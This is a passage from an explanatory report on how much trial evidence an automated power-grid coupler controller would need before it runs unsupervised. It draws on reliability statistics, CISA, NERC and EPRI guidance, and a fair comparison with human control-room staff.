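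Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that a system might face less strict requirements early in its operating life. They treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence cannot settle. A regulator or government would have to openly accept more uncertainty during the coupler controller's first years of limited authority than the final target allows.

### How official guidance compares

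CISA's recommendations come closest to this programme. It recommends quick, low-fidelity tests first, then more realistic test systems, and use in production only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere. It also tells owners to set thresholds at which control returns to systems without AI, to plan for new kinds of failure, and to record AI decisions under a separate identity. But it does not define "sufficient" or specify a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate.

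The guidance is also more cautious about the final stage, advising owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop and warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. An unsupervised coupler controller would go beyond this advice. The guidance is voluntary and advises limiting such control, not banning it, so an operator could still proceed but would have to explain why its evidence justified doing so.

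NERC's standards on real-time assessments, certified staff and remedial action schemes do not set a trial period for a learned controller. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning in real-time operations as support for operators' decisions.

EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) likewise presents assistants. One answers questions about control-room alarms, and another prepares and runs grid studies after an engineer approves their scope. EPRI is also experimenting with a version that examines how relays would respond to faults, which could speed up the protection studies for a controller's permitted topologies. None of these tools switches grid equipment, so EPRI did not need to specify acceptance criteria for unsupervised control.

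### Comparing the controller with human operators

Control-room staff never had to complete 30 years without a dangerous state before they were allowed to switch a coupler. Requiring this of an automated controller may seem unfair, and may make the grid less safe if the controller would have done better than the staff. Littlewood and Strigini accept a similar argument for robotic surgery, where surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot would reduce the risk.

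The amount of evidence needed to show that the controller is safer than staff depends on how often staff cause dangerous states. If they caused two a year in the region, one and a half years without one under the controller would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. If they caused one in 50 years, the controller would need 150 such years. An operator therefore has to measure the human rate before it can say whether the 30-year standard is too strict or too lenient.

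General reliability figures cannot provide this rate. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports NERC's finding that the North American grid continued to perform reliably in 2025. That result depends on operators, planners, protection systems and spare capacity together, so it does not show how often a switching decision left a region insecure. The operator could estimate the human rate from its own archive by recalculating N-1 security for past states and reviewing the decisions that led to each violation.

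The definition of a dangerous state has to be the same for staff and the controller. If the grid operator excuses deliberate violations like those Koster observed at TenneT because staff had good reasons for them, it also has to excuse the controller's violations when the same reasons apply.

The controller and the staff also have to be compared under the same conditions. The controller hands over to staff in storms and other difficult situations, so comparing overall annual rates would make it look safer than it is. Suppose staff cause two dangerous states a year overall, but only one every two years in conditions where the controller would be allowed to act. The controller has to beat the second rate, and showing that it does takes six years without a dangerous state instead of one and a half. During the stage of limited authority, the operator could randomly assign weeks to the controller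 or the staff, so that neither gets the easier ones.

Grids run by people and grids run by an automated controller can have dangerous states at the same rate and still face different risks. If a heatwave exposes a flaw in the controller, ten copies of it may make the same mistake in the same minute, which ten human control rooms are unlikely to do. Human operators can also phone a neighbouring control room or notice that a reading makes no sense, although a phone call in 2006 did not prevent the line at Landesbergen from tripping. The comparison should count the amount of supply lost and the number of regions affected at once, as well as the number of dangerous states.

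Littlewood and Strigini point out that even the requirement that a new computer must not increase risk is often ambiguous. Their example is an alarm system, whose effect depends on false alarms, missed alarms and how operators react to both. Similarly, the coupler controller might make fewer switching errors than staff but leave them less practised for the hours when they have to take over. The fair comparison is therefore between the whole control room with the controller and without it.
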